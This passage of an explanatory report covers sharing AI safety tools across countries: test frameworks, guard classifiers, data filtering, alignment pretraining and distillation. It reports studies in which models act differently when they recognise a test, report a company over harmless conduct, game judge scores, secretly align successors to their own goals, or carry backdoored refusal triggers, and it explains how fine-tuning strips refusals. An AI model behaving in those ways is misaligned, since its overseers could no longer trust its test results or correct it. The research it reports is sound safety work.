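3. Suppose the model recommends encrypting the passwords and keeping the key on another server. This sounds competent, but anyone who gets the key can reverse the encryption.
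4. The scorer gives the question, the ideal answer and the model's answer to a second model, the grader, which marks the answer wrong.
5. Inspect does the same with the other questions. If the model gets 12 of 16 right, its score is 75%.

Anyone who doubts the score can open the log and read each answer beside its grade. This check is useful because the model under test grades its own answers by default in tests like this one, though a careful tester would choose a different grader.

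To test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the tester changes only the dataset and the grading guidance. For an agent, the solver can provide tools and a sealed-off computer (a sandbox), and the scorer can check whether the agent found a password hidden there. The same software can therefore measure a model's caution about hacking or its skill at it.

### Ready-made tests and automated auditors

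Singapore's Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is aimed more at businesses that want to check a chatbot before launch. A primer from its developer, the AI Verify Foundation (2024), describes a toolkit that businesses run on their own machines. The toolkit combines standard tests, including some from the American collections HELM and BIG-bench, with red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad answers. Businesses can add their own questions, for example about local culture. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, has also written testing guidelines and is adding the tests it recommends to the toolkit.

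Both tools require someone to think of the questions. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of that work. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a model learning that its operator plans to shut it down. An "auditor" model then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A "judge" model scores the transcript for traits such as deception.

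Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 of these starting instructions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was among the four worst for misaligned behaviour, along with three American models, GPT-4o and two of Google's Gemini models. Anthropic called the results very provisional, since 111 scenarios miss many unusual cases. People also need to read the transcripts, because in some of them models tried to report a company for something as harmless as putting sugar in sweets.

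Petri runs on Inspect, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also works on Inspect, so that people will see Petri's results as neutral. The handover might reassure a Chinese laboratory a little, although Meridian Labs develops Petri with the British government's institute.

### How a filter model works

A guard classifier applies a policy that lists and defines forbidden categories of content, and when it flags a text, it usually names the category the text falls under. The label of safe or unsafe is based on a probability. Llama Guard, for example, begins its verdict with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score. The developer chooses a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it.

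Suppose a developer tries a filter on 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are harmful (all the numbers are invented):

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 45 | 35 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless prompts blocked (false alarms) | 38 | 5 |
| F1 score | 68% | 78% |

The F1 score, a common summary of a filter's accuracy, is twice the number of correct blocks divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. The higher threshold scores better here, even though it misses three times as many harmful prompts. But the lower threshold is better if a miss does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it surely does for weapons requests.

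False alarms become a bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful prompts are rarer. If 50 prompts in 100,000 were harmful, the lower threshold would block about 4,000 harmless prompts to catch 45 harmful ones.

Three of the best-known guard classifiers come from Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba:

| | Llama Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and year | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Alibaba, 2025 |
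| Size at first release (weights) | 7 billion | About 20 and 120 billion | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion |
| Policy | Six categories, which users can change in the prompt | Users supply their own | Built-in categories, with a strict and a loose mode |
| Output | Safe or unsafe, and the category | A verdict with written reasoning | Safe, controversial or unsafe, and the category |
| What the developer published | Weights and a paper | Weights and a technical report | Weights and a technical report |

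None of the three developers published its full training data, so a rival can use the finished filters immediately but would need to gather its own examples to build another. OpenAI's design is the easiest to adapt because the user can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. That also makes it easy to write a policy for political censorship. OpenAI's model is slow and expensive to run because it is large and reasons about every message. Alibaba reports competitive results for its smallest model, which is far cheaper to run.

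Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes treat controversial text differently and work much like two thresholds. For several Chinese and multilingual tests, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* averages the better mode's score on each test. A company must choose a mode before it knows what its users will ask, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

### Who uses whose tools

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clearest case of a Chinese laboratory using Inspect. Its July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, describes using the British software for two tests of AI agents, one on programming and one on practical tasks such as web research. Inspect ran each task in its own sandbox. The laboratory used OpenCompass, a Chinese framework, for its other general capability tests.

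Both Inspect tests measured capability, as background to the laboratory's risk assessment. On the practical tasks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.3% and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2%. A task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, so a model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would have an 83% chance of solving it. Two countries using the same software may still get results they can't compare unless they also agree on settings such as the number of attempts.

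Chinese testers also use American safety tests. DeepSeek included a test from Anthropic in its safety report on R1. Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation that worked with Z.ai, has used tests including the American WMDP and MASK to track models from 15 developers around the world. It launched a second version of its monitoring platform in July 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

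In the other direction, researchers have used Qwen3Guard to grade other models. *SalamahBench* (2026) uses the 8-billion-weight version in safety tests of Arabic language models. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) uses it to judge the general safety of medical models that handle images as well as text. These are research uses. Western companies that publicly rely on a Chinese filter to protect their customers are harder to find. Chinese tests may also be less widely adopted abroad. Researchers at several Beijing institutes developed *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a broad test of frontier risks, but there is little public sign that American or British testers use it.

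Governments have shared tools mostly with friendly countries. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in November 2024 without China, used both Inspect and Project Moonshot in a pilot test, as Bucknall and colleagues note. The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, for general knowledge, a tendency to make up facts, and performance in several languages. Later rounds added more languages and tests of AI agents. The pilot shows that institutes in different countries can use the same software, but it is weak evidence that rival countries would do so.

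It was also unclear who would test models for China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's counterpart to the British and American institutes was a coalition of existing bodies, which didn't seem set up to test leading models independently. But Chinese officials appear interested in common tests. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference reports that an action plan released there called for shared platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise.

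Singapore could be a useful intermediary, because American and Chinese laboratories may both find it easier to accept Singapore's test software than each other's. In December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought together more than 20 specialists from over six countries to discuss international agreement on safety testing, according to AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI and AI Verify Foundation AI Safety and Risk Management Workshop*.

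### Why these tools travel easily

A developer can try a safety test or filter in an afternoon and drop it if it doesn't help, because it runs outside the model. A training method changes the model itself, so a developer that adopts one risks making its product worse and has to repeat the work for each new base model. Tests and filters should therefore have a higher *a*, the chance of adoption in the decision rule.

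The recipient can also read a framework's code before running it to check for anything that would send its data abroad. A guard classifier is harder to check because nobody can read its weights the way they can read code.

Sharing Inspect reveals little about the sender's own models. The framework needs only a way to send prompts and receive answers, and it contains no information about how the model being tested was trained. A government can publish it and keep more dangerous test questions, such as those about weapons, private.

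Good test software still saves a rival a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that the British safety group Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, because Inspect already had features that Apollo would have needed months to develop. It also announces a further release of the institute's methods and some of its code, including advice on running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers, which would help with many things besides safety. Bucknall and colleagues expect shared infrastructure to add little to what AI can do, because so much similar software is already available.

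A filter is also easy to remove because it is separate from the model, so one that does a lot to protect a company's public chatbot may do nothing to stop a spy agency that has downloaded the model. Tse and colleagues still recommend releasing a filter with a model's weights because it prevents accidents, deters unskilled attackers and gives other developers something to build on.

### How a good score can mislead

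Public tests tend to end up in training data because developers gather text from the web, where people post test questions and discuss the answers. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions on its own, and its training text included the answers to 20 of the others. It may score 80 without being any more capable or careful. Testers can write new questions and keep them private, which is another reason to share the framework more freely than the dataset.

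A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, a problem called evaluation awareness. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro identified a fictional scenario as an alignment test in its written reasoning, though it didn't consistently act on this. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% on the same measure of awareness, the highest score in the comparison.

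Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to make tests more realistic. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios with more concrete detail and added a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and has the auditor redo any that look implausible. The changes cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But Anthropic counted only cases in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, so it doesn't know how much unwritten suspicion remains. Some models also took fewer drastic steps on their own, apparently because they missed the better-hidden temptation. A tester who hadn't read the transcripts could easily have mistaken this for good behaviour.

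Petri's third version has an add-on that tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Outside testers often lack these, even when they have the weights. This is a good argument for giving such a tool to a rival's own laboratories, which can run more realistic tests than any foreign government could.

A test also loses value when a high score becomes the goal. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a race for better scores could be useful if the test measures safety. Whether it is useful also depends on how developers raise their scores. If a developer trains a model directly on scores from Petri's judge, for example, the model may learn to write transcripts that the judge scores highly. DeepSeek had a similar problem when it trained R1 for too long on scores from its helpfulness reward model.

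Sharing a misleading test can make an accident more likely. In the decision rule, a test that finds no faults and changes nothing leaves *s* at zero. If the rival then puts its AI in charge of more things because of the good result, *r* goes up.

Even an accurate test only helps if somebody acts on the result. Inspect can show that a model failed a quarter of its questions, but the developer decides whether that is good enough for release. Publishing the result would put some pressure on the developer, but China has been cautious about doing so. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. CAICT rated nine of them medium risk but anonymized most of the results it reported, so customers would struggle to tell which models to avoid.

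Z.ai and Concordia's voluntary framework ties test results to release decisions. A country that shares a test could similarly include the score at which its own laboratories would delay a release, and ask the recipient to state its own threshold.

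## Open-weight models that carry their safety training with them

Safety would be harder to ignore than a test result if it came inside the model a laboratory was building on. If an American company released the weights of a strong, well-behaved base model, Chinese developers who started from it would avoid the expense of pre-training and inherit its safety without having to choose it.

How much safety rival programs would inherit depends on how the American company made the model safe. The company could remove dangerous material from the pre-training text, so that the model never learned it, or add text about AI systems that behave well. Or it could use post-training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, which is the usual approach and the easiest to undo.

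### Knowledge the model never had

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested removing text about dangerous biology from training data. The study trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. A keyword list flagged any document containing at least two of its terms. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training text. A gentler filter used a small classifier to check flagged documents from the last stage of training and keep the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

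The researchers used the biology questions from WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, to measure what the models had learned. A model can score 46% on the public version by always picking the longest answer, so they used stricter versions. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

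The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the same subjects. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. That is more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards lasted.

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, so an agent that can search the web may be able to look up what was filtered out. They also point out that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, and the harder part is probably finding good training material. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, which might stop a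 lone criminal but is a small sum for a government. Filtering therefore protects much better against amateurs who misuse a model than against a state that wants to restore the missing knowledge.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic and harmful text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise documents to learn facts about a virus, but can be rude or go along with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. A state that fears its rival will lose control of an AI system is mainly worried about the system's behaviour, so filtering leaves much of its problem unsolved.

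### Stories about well-behaved AI

The web contains many descriptions of AI systems that lie, scheme and seize power, in both science fiction and safety research. A model trained on this text may learn that an AI is supposed to act that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by generating millions of documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, in forms such as news articles, research papers and stories. They added these documents to the training text of some models, at about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving well, and another's showed them behaving badly.

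Each model then had to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can align it with the developers' goals or secretly align it with its own. The table gives the share of bad choices each model made before any post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
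| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and it also helped in situations that the new documents had not covered.

All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues also report that the effect survived benign further training.

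The researchers' own post-training made the well-behaved model slightly worse in several settings, and a rival's might do more damage. The researchers attribute the decline to the safety examples in post-training, which dealt with misuse and toxic language, while the earlier documents dealt with deception and power-seeking. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave in general.

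The tests used small models and two-choice questions in English. Tice and colleagues did not try the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used to make R1 a reasoning model, so it is unclear how much of the good behaviour would survive training at a leading Chinese laboratory.

### Why refusals wear off

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues explain this by quoting Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. A model that refuses to write an exploit usually still has the ability to write one.

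Suppose a company trains such a model on 10,000 polite conversations with customers. Training adjusts the model's weights to make those conversations more likely. If none of them contains a refusal, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse, and every example trains it to do what the user asked. The company gets a better customer-service agent and may never check whether it has become more willing to help with an attack.

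Tice and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pre-training. This makes refusals easier to undo, because they are trained in after pre-training, and it is the best reason to teach good behaviour during pre-training instead.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards added late in training harder to remove. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal processing. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it resisted clever prompts about as well as filtering did, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly made it ineffective. Most earlier methods failed within several hundred steps of further training, and often within a few dozen.

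Circuit breaking and filtering worked best together. The combination stopped models from using a dangerous passage supplied in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. Every defence failed when an attack combined further training with a supplied passage. The researchers also taught models false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. Tamper-resistant training has improved a lot, but only for some kinds of knowledge and only in small models.

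### Llama and gpt-oss in China

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese laboratories started from Meta's open-weight Llama, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025). Some of this borrowing could not have transferred any safety training, because a laboratory that copies Llama's architecture but trains its own weights inherits none of Meta's training.

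DeepSeek later built smaller models that imitate R1's reasoning, starting from Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Since R1 was easy to jailbreak, training on its answers was unlikely to strengthen any refusals in the starting model. A model can also inherit only as much safety as its starting model has, and Llama-3.3-70B did worst in the *ForesightSafety-SAGE* tests.

OpenAI's gpt-oss looked like a better candidate because it was among the American models that resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's in CAISI's 2025 comparison. But a Chinese developer had little reason to start from it. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above its larger version on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare models' answers. Companies can game that leaderboard, but by Raschka's measure the best American open-weight model is still behind the best Chinese one.

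The leading Chinese laboratories pre-train their own base models, so a free American model would mainly appeal to smaller companies, universities and public offices, which already have good domestic options. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had adopted localised versions of DeepSeek's models. Safer software in those offices would be worthwhile, but it would do little to prevent an accident with China's most advanced system. Some Chinese users would also worry about hidden behaviour in American weights.

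### Chinese choices in other countries' products

Safety training carried in open weights now flows mostly from China to other countries, including the United States. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than the American share of 15.8%. By September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned or otherwise derived models on the site were built on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen for its main language model, and American companies use Chinese models widely. The Wire China reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular coding leaderboard within a day of its release.

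A developer in Singapore or California who builds on one of these models inherits decisions made in Hangzhou or Beijing about what the model should know and refuse. Some of those decisions are political, and others concern safety. For example, anyone who builds on Kimi K3.1 Pro inherits its reduced ability to write exploits. But Moonshot probably reduced that ability in post-training, so further training may restore it, much as further training weakens refusals.

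The standard open-source licences for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 let people modify and redistribute the models freely, without requiring anyone to preserve their safeguards.

This gives the United States a further reason to share filtering methods with Chinese laboratories. If DeepSeek removed material on biological weapons from the pre-training data for its next open model, American companies that built on the model would benefit, and so would anyone an amateur might otherwise harm using a downloaded copy.

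### How long China will keep releasing weights

In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for encouraging open source but also for better protection against loss of control. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. Open models bring Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill, and they put pressure on expensive American rivals. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve every user. Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissent would end open release, because the state already controls the Chinese internet closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more plausible reason for ending it.

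By then, the commerce ministry had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system that would bar the most sensitive models from public release or keep them in the country.

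The draft export rules that followed on 16 October were much milder. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that they would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion weights, but would exempt models that are already open and automatically license future open releases. Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes the ministry as aiming to approve such cases almost immediately. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said the rules would also ban exports of large models trained on the country's "core data".

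Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, well above the proposed threshold. Moonshot released its full weights anyway, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) celebrated the release in late November. So Beijing still seems to want open models, but the ministry could stop granting the licence automatically.

The companies may restrict open-weight releases themselves. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a new risk policy under which DeepSeek compares each model with existing ones in areas such as cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in those areas, but one that matches or beats it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in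 a risk area, DeepSeek must document a sufficient safety margin before publishing the weights.

The policy also requires DeepSeek to test open-weight candidates without the filters that protect its own service. This addresses the weakness that let R1's downloadable version give so many unsafe answers. The policy dates from December, so no release has yet shown how strictly DeepSeek will apply it.

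### One base model for two countries

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a much closer form of sharing. The two governments would merge a leading laboratory from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and fund the merged lab well enough to keep it ahead of all others. The lab would train one base model, then fine-tune an American and a Chinese version to suit each country's politics and values. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

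Goldstein and Salib argue that a leader could end the race by sharing its best model, since both countries can use the same model at once, but its rival would suspect it of keeping a better one secret. A joint laboratory that is always at the frontier is meant to remove that suspicion. They also expect the laboratory to take more care over alignment, since neither country would fear falling behind.

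They do not discuss what the national fine-tuning would do to the base model's safety. The experiments on small models suggest some rough answers:

| Safety property of the shared model | Likely result of national fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ignorance of weapons biology | Mostly survives, unless a government trains the knowledge back in or supplies documents |
| A tendency not to deceive or seek power | Probably survives in part, but heavy reinforcement learning could change this |
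| Refusals | Weaken unless each country includes refusals in its own training |
| Filters around the model | Do not transfer with the weights, so each country must add its own |

The most durable protection would therefore depend on the two countries agreeing, before pre-training, what knowledge to keep out of both versions. They might agree on pathogens, but agreeing on hacking would be much harder because both want that knowledge for defence and probably for attack. To protect the rest, the laboratory could run the same safety tests before and after each country's fine-tuning and show both governments what had changed.

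In a joint laboratory, Chinese and American engineers would build the safety measures together, so both would know how to repeat them on the next model. Released weights can't give them that knowledge. The two countries' models would also share the base model's mistakes, so a hidden tendency to deceive could appear in both countries' most important systems at once.

The proposal deals less well with secret development. Either government could take the shared model and the staff's knowledge and build something better in secret, and the joint laboratory would have made this easier. Even if the joint laboratory were ahead of every other known laboratory, that would not be much reassurance. With American chip controls still tightening, the two governments are also a long way from sharing computing power equally.

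### The price of a model worth building on

Many Chinese developers would want an American open-weight model only if it were better than the Chinese ones. Being better would also make it more useful to the Chinese military, to criminals and to every other government.

In the decision rule, *a* (the chance of adoption) and *C* (the harm from added capability) would tend to rise together. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a fully adopted safe base model is worth 1 to the sharer. A model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro might add no harm, but with a 5% chance of adoption it would be worth only 0.05. A much stronger model might have a 50% chance of adoption, for a safety benefit of 0.5. If its extra capability does 0.8 of harm, releasing it leaves the sharer 0.3 worse off. A strong model with large gaps in its dangerous knowledge would do less harm than one without them, but it would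 still be better than the weaker model at everything else.

A strong American release could also loosen DeepSeek's restrictions. Under its policy, DeepSeek compares its models with the strongest open-weight model. If a new American open-weight model became the best at hacking, DeepSeek could publish models with stronger hacking abilities than before without extra checks. An American model with little knowledge of pathogens would not loosen the restrictions for biological risks.

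The pre-training methods may be better exports than the models. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents at the end of base training. One model received an extra billion tokens of training, half of them from the new documents, and 15.2% of its choices were bad after post-training. Another received ten times as many new documents, spread throughout base training, and 13.2% of its choices were bad. The documents are public, so a Chinese laboratory could add them, or its own translations, to a base model it already has.

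This would transfer almost no capability. The treated models scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven standard tests, which might deter a competitive laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues have also published their filtering code, while holding back the dangerous text it removed. A rival would still have to choose to use either method, and a safe base model was supposed to remove the need for that choice. But Z.ai's risk framework already recommends filtering, so at least one Chinese laboratory may mainly need help with the details.

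## What passes from one model to another through distillation

Released weights carry whatever safety training their developer gave them. A company that keeps its weights secret usually still sells access to its model, and a rival can distil that model (the teacher) by training its own (the student) on the teacher's answers. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a huge scale. If the students acquired the teachers' safe behaviour along with their capabilities, American laboratories would be exporting safety unintentionally. Experiments on small models suggest that capabilities transfer much more easily than safe behaviour does.

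### Copying the words or the probabilities

In sequence distillation, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student learns to predict those answers word by word, as a model does with web pages in pre-training. Let S(yₜ) be the probability that the student gives to the word the teacher wrote at position t, given the prompt and all the earlier words. Training lowers this penalty:

sequence loss = −Σₜ log S(yₜ)

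In logit distillation, the student tries to match the probability T(v) that the teacher gives to every possible next word v, including the words it didn't write. (Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.) The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

logit loss = Σₜ Σᵥ T(v) × log[T(v) / S(v)]

Suppose someone asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and the two models give these probabilities to the first word of the answer (the numbers are invented):

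| First word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 70% | 50% |
| Use | 29.9% | 49.99% |
| Sorry | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If the teacher writes "Hold", the sequence loss for that word is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and training on it makes "Hold" more likely and the other words less likely. The logit loss is about 0.08, and training on it also raises the probability of "Sorry" towards 0.1%. The student therefore learns the teacher's small probability of refusing, even though the teacher didn't refuse.

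Distillation on sampled sequences and distillation on logits would produce the same student if samples were unlimited, because the average sequence loss equals the logit loss plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. But a set of a few thousand sampled sequences may contain no examples of the teacher's rare behaviors.

An API, which lets programs send questions to a model, usually returns only text, so a company that relies on one can use only sequence distillation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate the probability it gives every possible next token, which logit distillation requires, though that method works best when both models divide text into the same tokens. An American developer can therefore use either method on Kimi K3.1 Pro, while a Chinese company can usually use only sequence distillation on Claude.

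### A hidden refusal that text did not carry

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models one of two hidden properties and checked which reached the students. Some teachers had trained on questions from GPQA, a very hard science test, or ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. Others had a backdoor that made them refuse when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

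The students never saw the science questions or any example of the backdoor. They trained on 3,000 general questions or 3,000 requests for lists of numbers, learning from either the teacher's text or its probabilities. The table gives averages for four students. For the backdoor, it shows how often the students refused when the trigger was present.

| | Before | Text of answers | Text of number lists | Probabilities on answers | Probabilities on number lists |
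|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA score | 26.25% | 31.06% | 29.42% | 31.06% | 28.15% |
| ARC-Challenge score | 72.74% | 75.90% | 75.09% | 75.24% | 74.66% |
| Triggered refusals | 0.75% | 1.12% | 1.12% | 57.50% | 5.00% |

The GPQA result is weak evidence that distillation transfers skill. Random guessing would score 25%, and the smallest student gained only ten correct answers out of 198 from training on ordinary answers. Its teacher had also been trained on the test questions, so the student benefited from that exposure. The ARC result is better evidence, because those teachers had been trained only on the practice questions. The same small student rose from 50.00% to 57.25%, while a student of an otherwise identical teacher without the ARC training fell to 49.23%.

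The backdoor hardly passed through text with any of the four triggers that Mansurov and colleagues tried, even though the teachers refused at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present. Through probabilities, it reached 85.5% in one student and 19% in another. The 57.5% average is for the most successful trigger, the common words "name", "difference" and "many" scattered through the prompt. Across all four triggers, the average for probabilities on ordinary answers was 31%.

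The knife example shows how this could happen. A teacher with a 0.1% chance of refusing an ordinary question would refuse about three times in 3,000 answers, so a student that trains only on the answers would have very little to learn from. But a student that trains on the teacher's probabilities gets a small push towards refusal on every question. The trigger made of common words probably worked best because those words also appear in ordinary questions, where they would make the teacher slightly more likely to refuse.

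These experiments used models from two families, with no more than four billion parameters, and most results came from a single training run. Every student came from the same family as its teacher.

An ordinary refusal is also conditional, triggered by a harmful request, though Mansurov and colleagues did not test ordinary safety training. A company that wants coding skill sends the teacher model coding questions, and the answers contain hardly any refusals. So the student model probably learns to code without learning when the teacher would refuse.

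The parallel is imperfect. Dangerous subjects overlap with harmless ones, so even ordinary answers about network security may include a warning or leave something out, and the student can learn from that. The distiller can also ask harmful questions, and the student could then learn from the refusals. When the student is trained on text alone, how much safety behavior transfers therefore depends mostly on which prompts the distiller chooses.

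### Subliminal learning

Some traits pass through text that seems unrelated to them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the same model on those lists. The copy came to prefer owls. The researchers called this subliminal learning and also found it when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning instead of numbers.

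Their explanation relied on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights differ from the shared ones by a small change, Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight. A training step that shrinks the squared difference between their outputs changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. This step can't point away from Δ, because ΔᵀJᵀJΔ is the squared length of JΔ and is never negative. Learning to copy the numbers therefore tends to pull the student's weights towards the teacher's, including the changes behind its preference for owls. A student that started from different weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

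In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside two models, one with four billion weights and one with seven billion. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a particular way. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers the student would train on, the preference almost stopped passing to the student. When they removed the student's own vector after training, over half of the behaviour it had learned disappeared. For some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, no vector changed the model's preferences, and a liking for those animals didn't pass to the student.

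Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning doesn't pass between different models, because they represent ideas differently. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that it does, though usually much more weakly. The study used small models that researchers had pre-trained several times with different starting weights or with the same text in a different order. The table shows how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every comparison student, and the typical increase in those cases.

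| What teacher and student had in common | Share of runs | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

These models had 160 million weights, and transfer between different models was often strongest after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and designs. When Tang and colleagues let students learn from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some with billions of weights. Shared starting weights gave no consistent advantage.

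The findings are consistent if shared weights strengthen the effect but aren't necessary for it. The steering-vector account explains the strong transfer between copies of one model. Between different models, some of the signal may lie in simple features that any student can learn. Tang and colleagues generated lists of numbers that preserved only how often each of the teacher's numbers appeared, and trained copies of the teacher's model on them. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. Tang and colleagues also showed that an ordinary optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can produce the effect if it takes large enough steps. Blank and colleagues had doubted this.

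Claude and DeepSeek's models don't share starting weights, so Claude's caution is unlikely to pass strongly to DeepSeek's models through unrelated text. It might pass a little better through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through prose that researchers had filtered to remove any mention of those preferences.

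Within one family, even a change in willingness to refuse can spread this way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used steering vectors to weaken the refusals of two teachers with seven billion weights. The teachers then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and copies of the original models trained on the answers. The researchers measured the share of the damage that passed:

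transfer ratio = (rise in the student's unsafe answers) / (rise in the teacher's unsafe answers)

At the strongest setting, the damaged Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student did so 60% of the time, compared with 6% for a student of the undamaged teacher. The student's increase was therefore 54 percentage points to the teacher's 88, a ratio of 0.61. For Llama 2 the ratio was 0.32, and almost none of the unsafe behavior passed to the student until the damage to the teacher was severe. The test had only 100 prompts.

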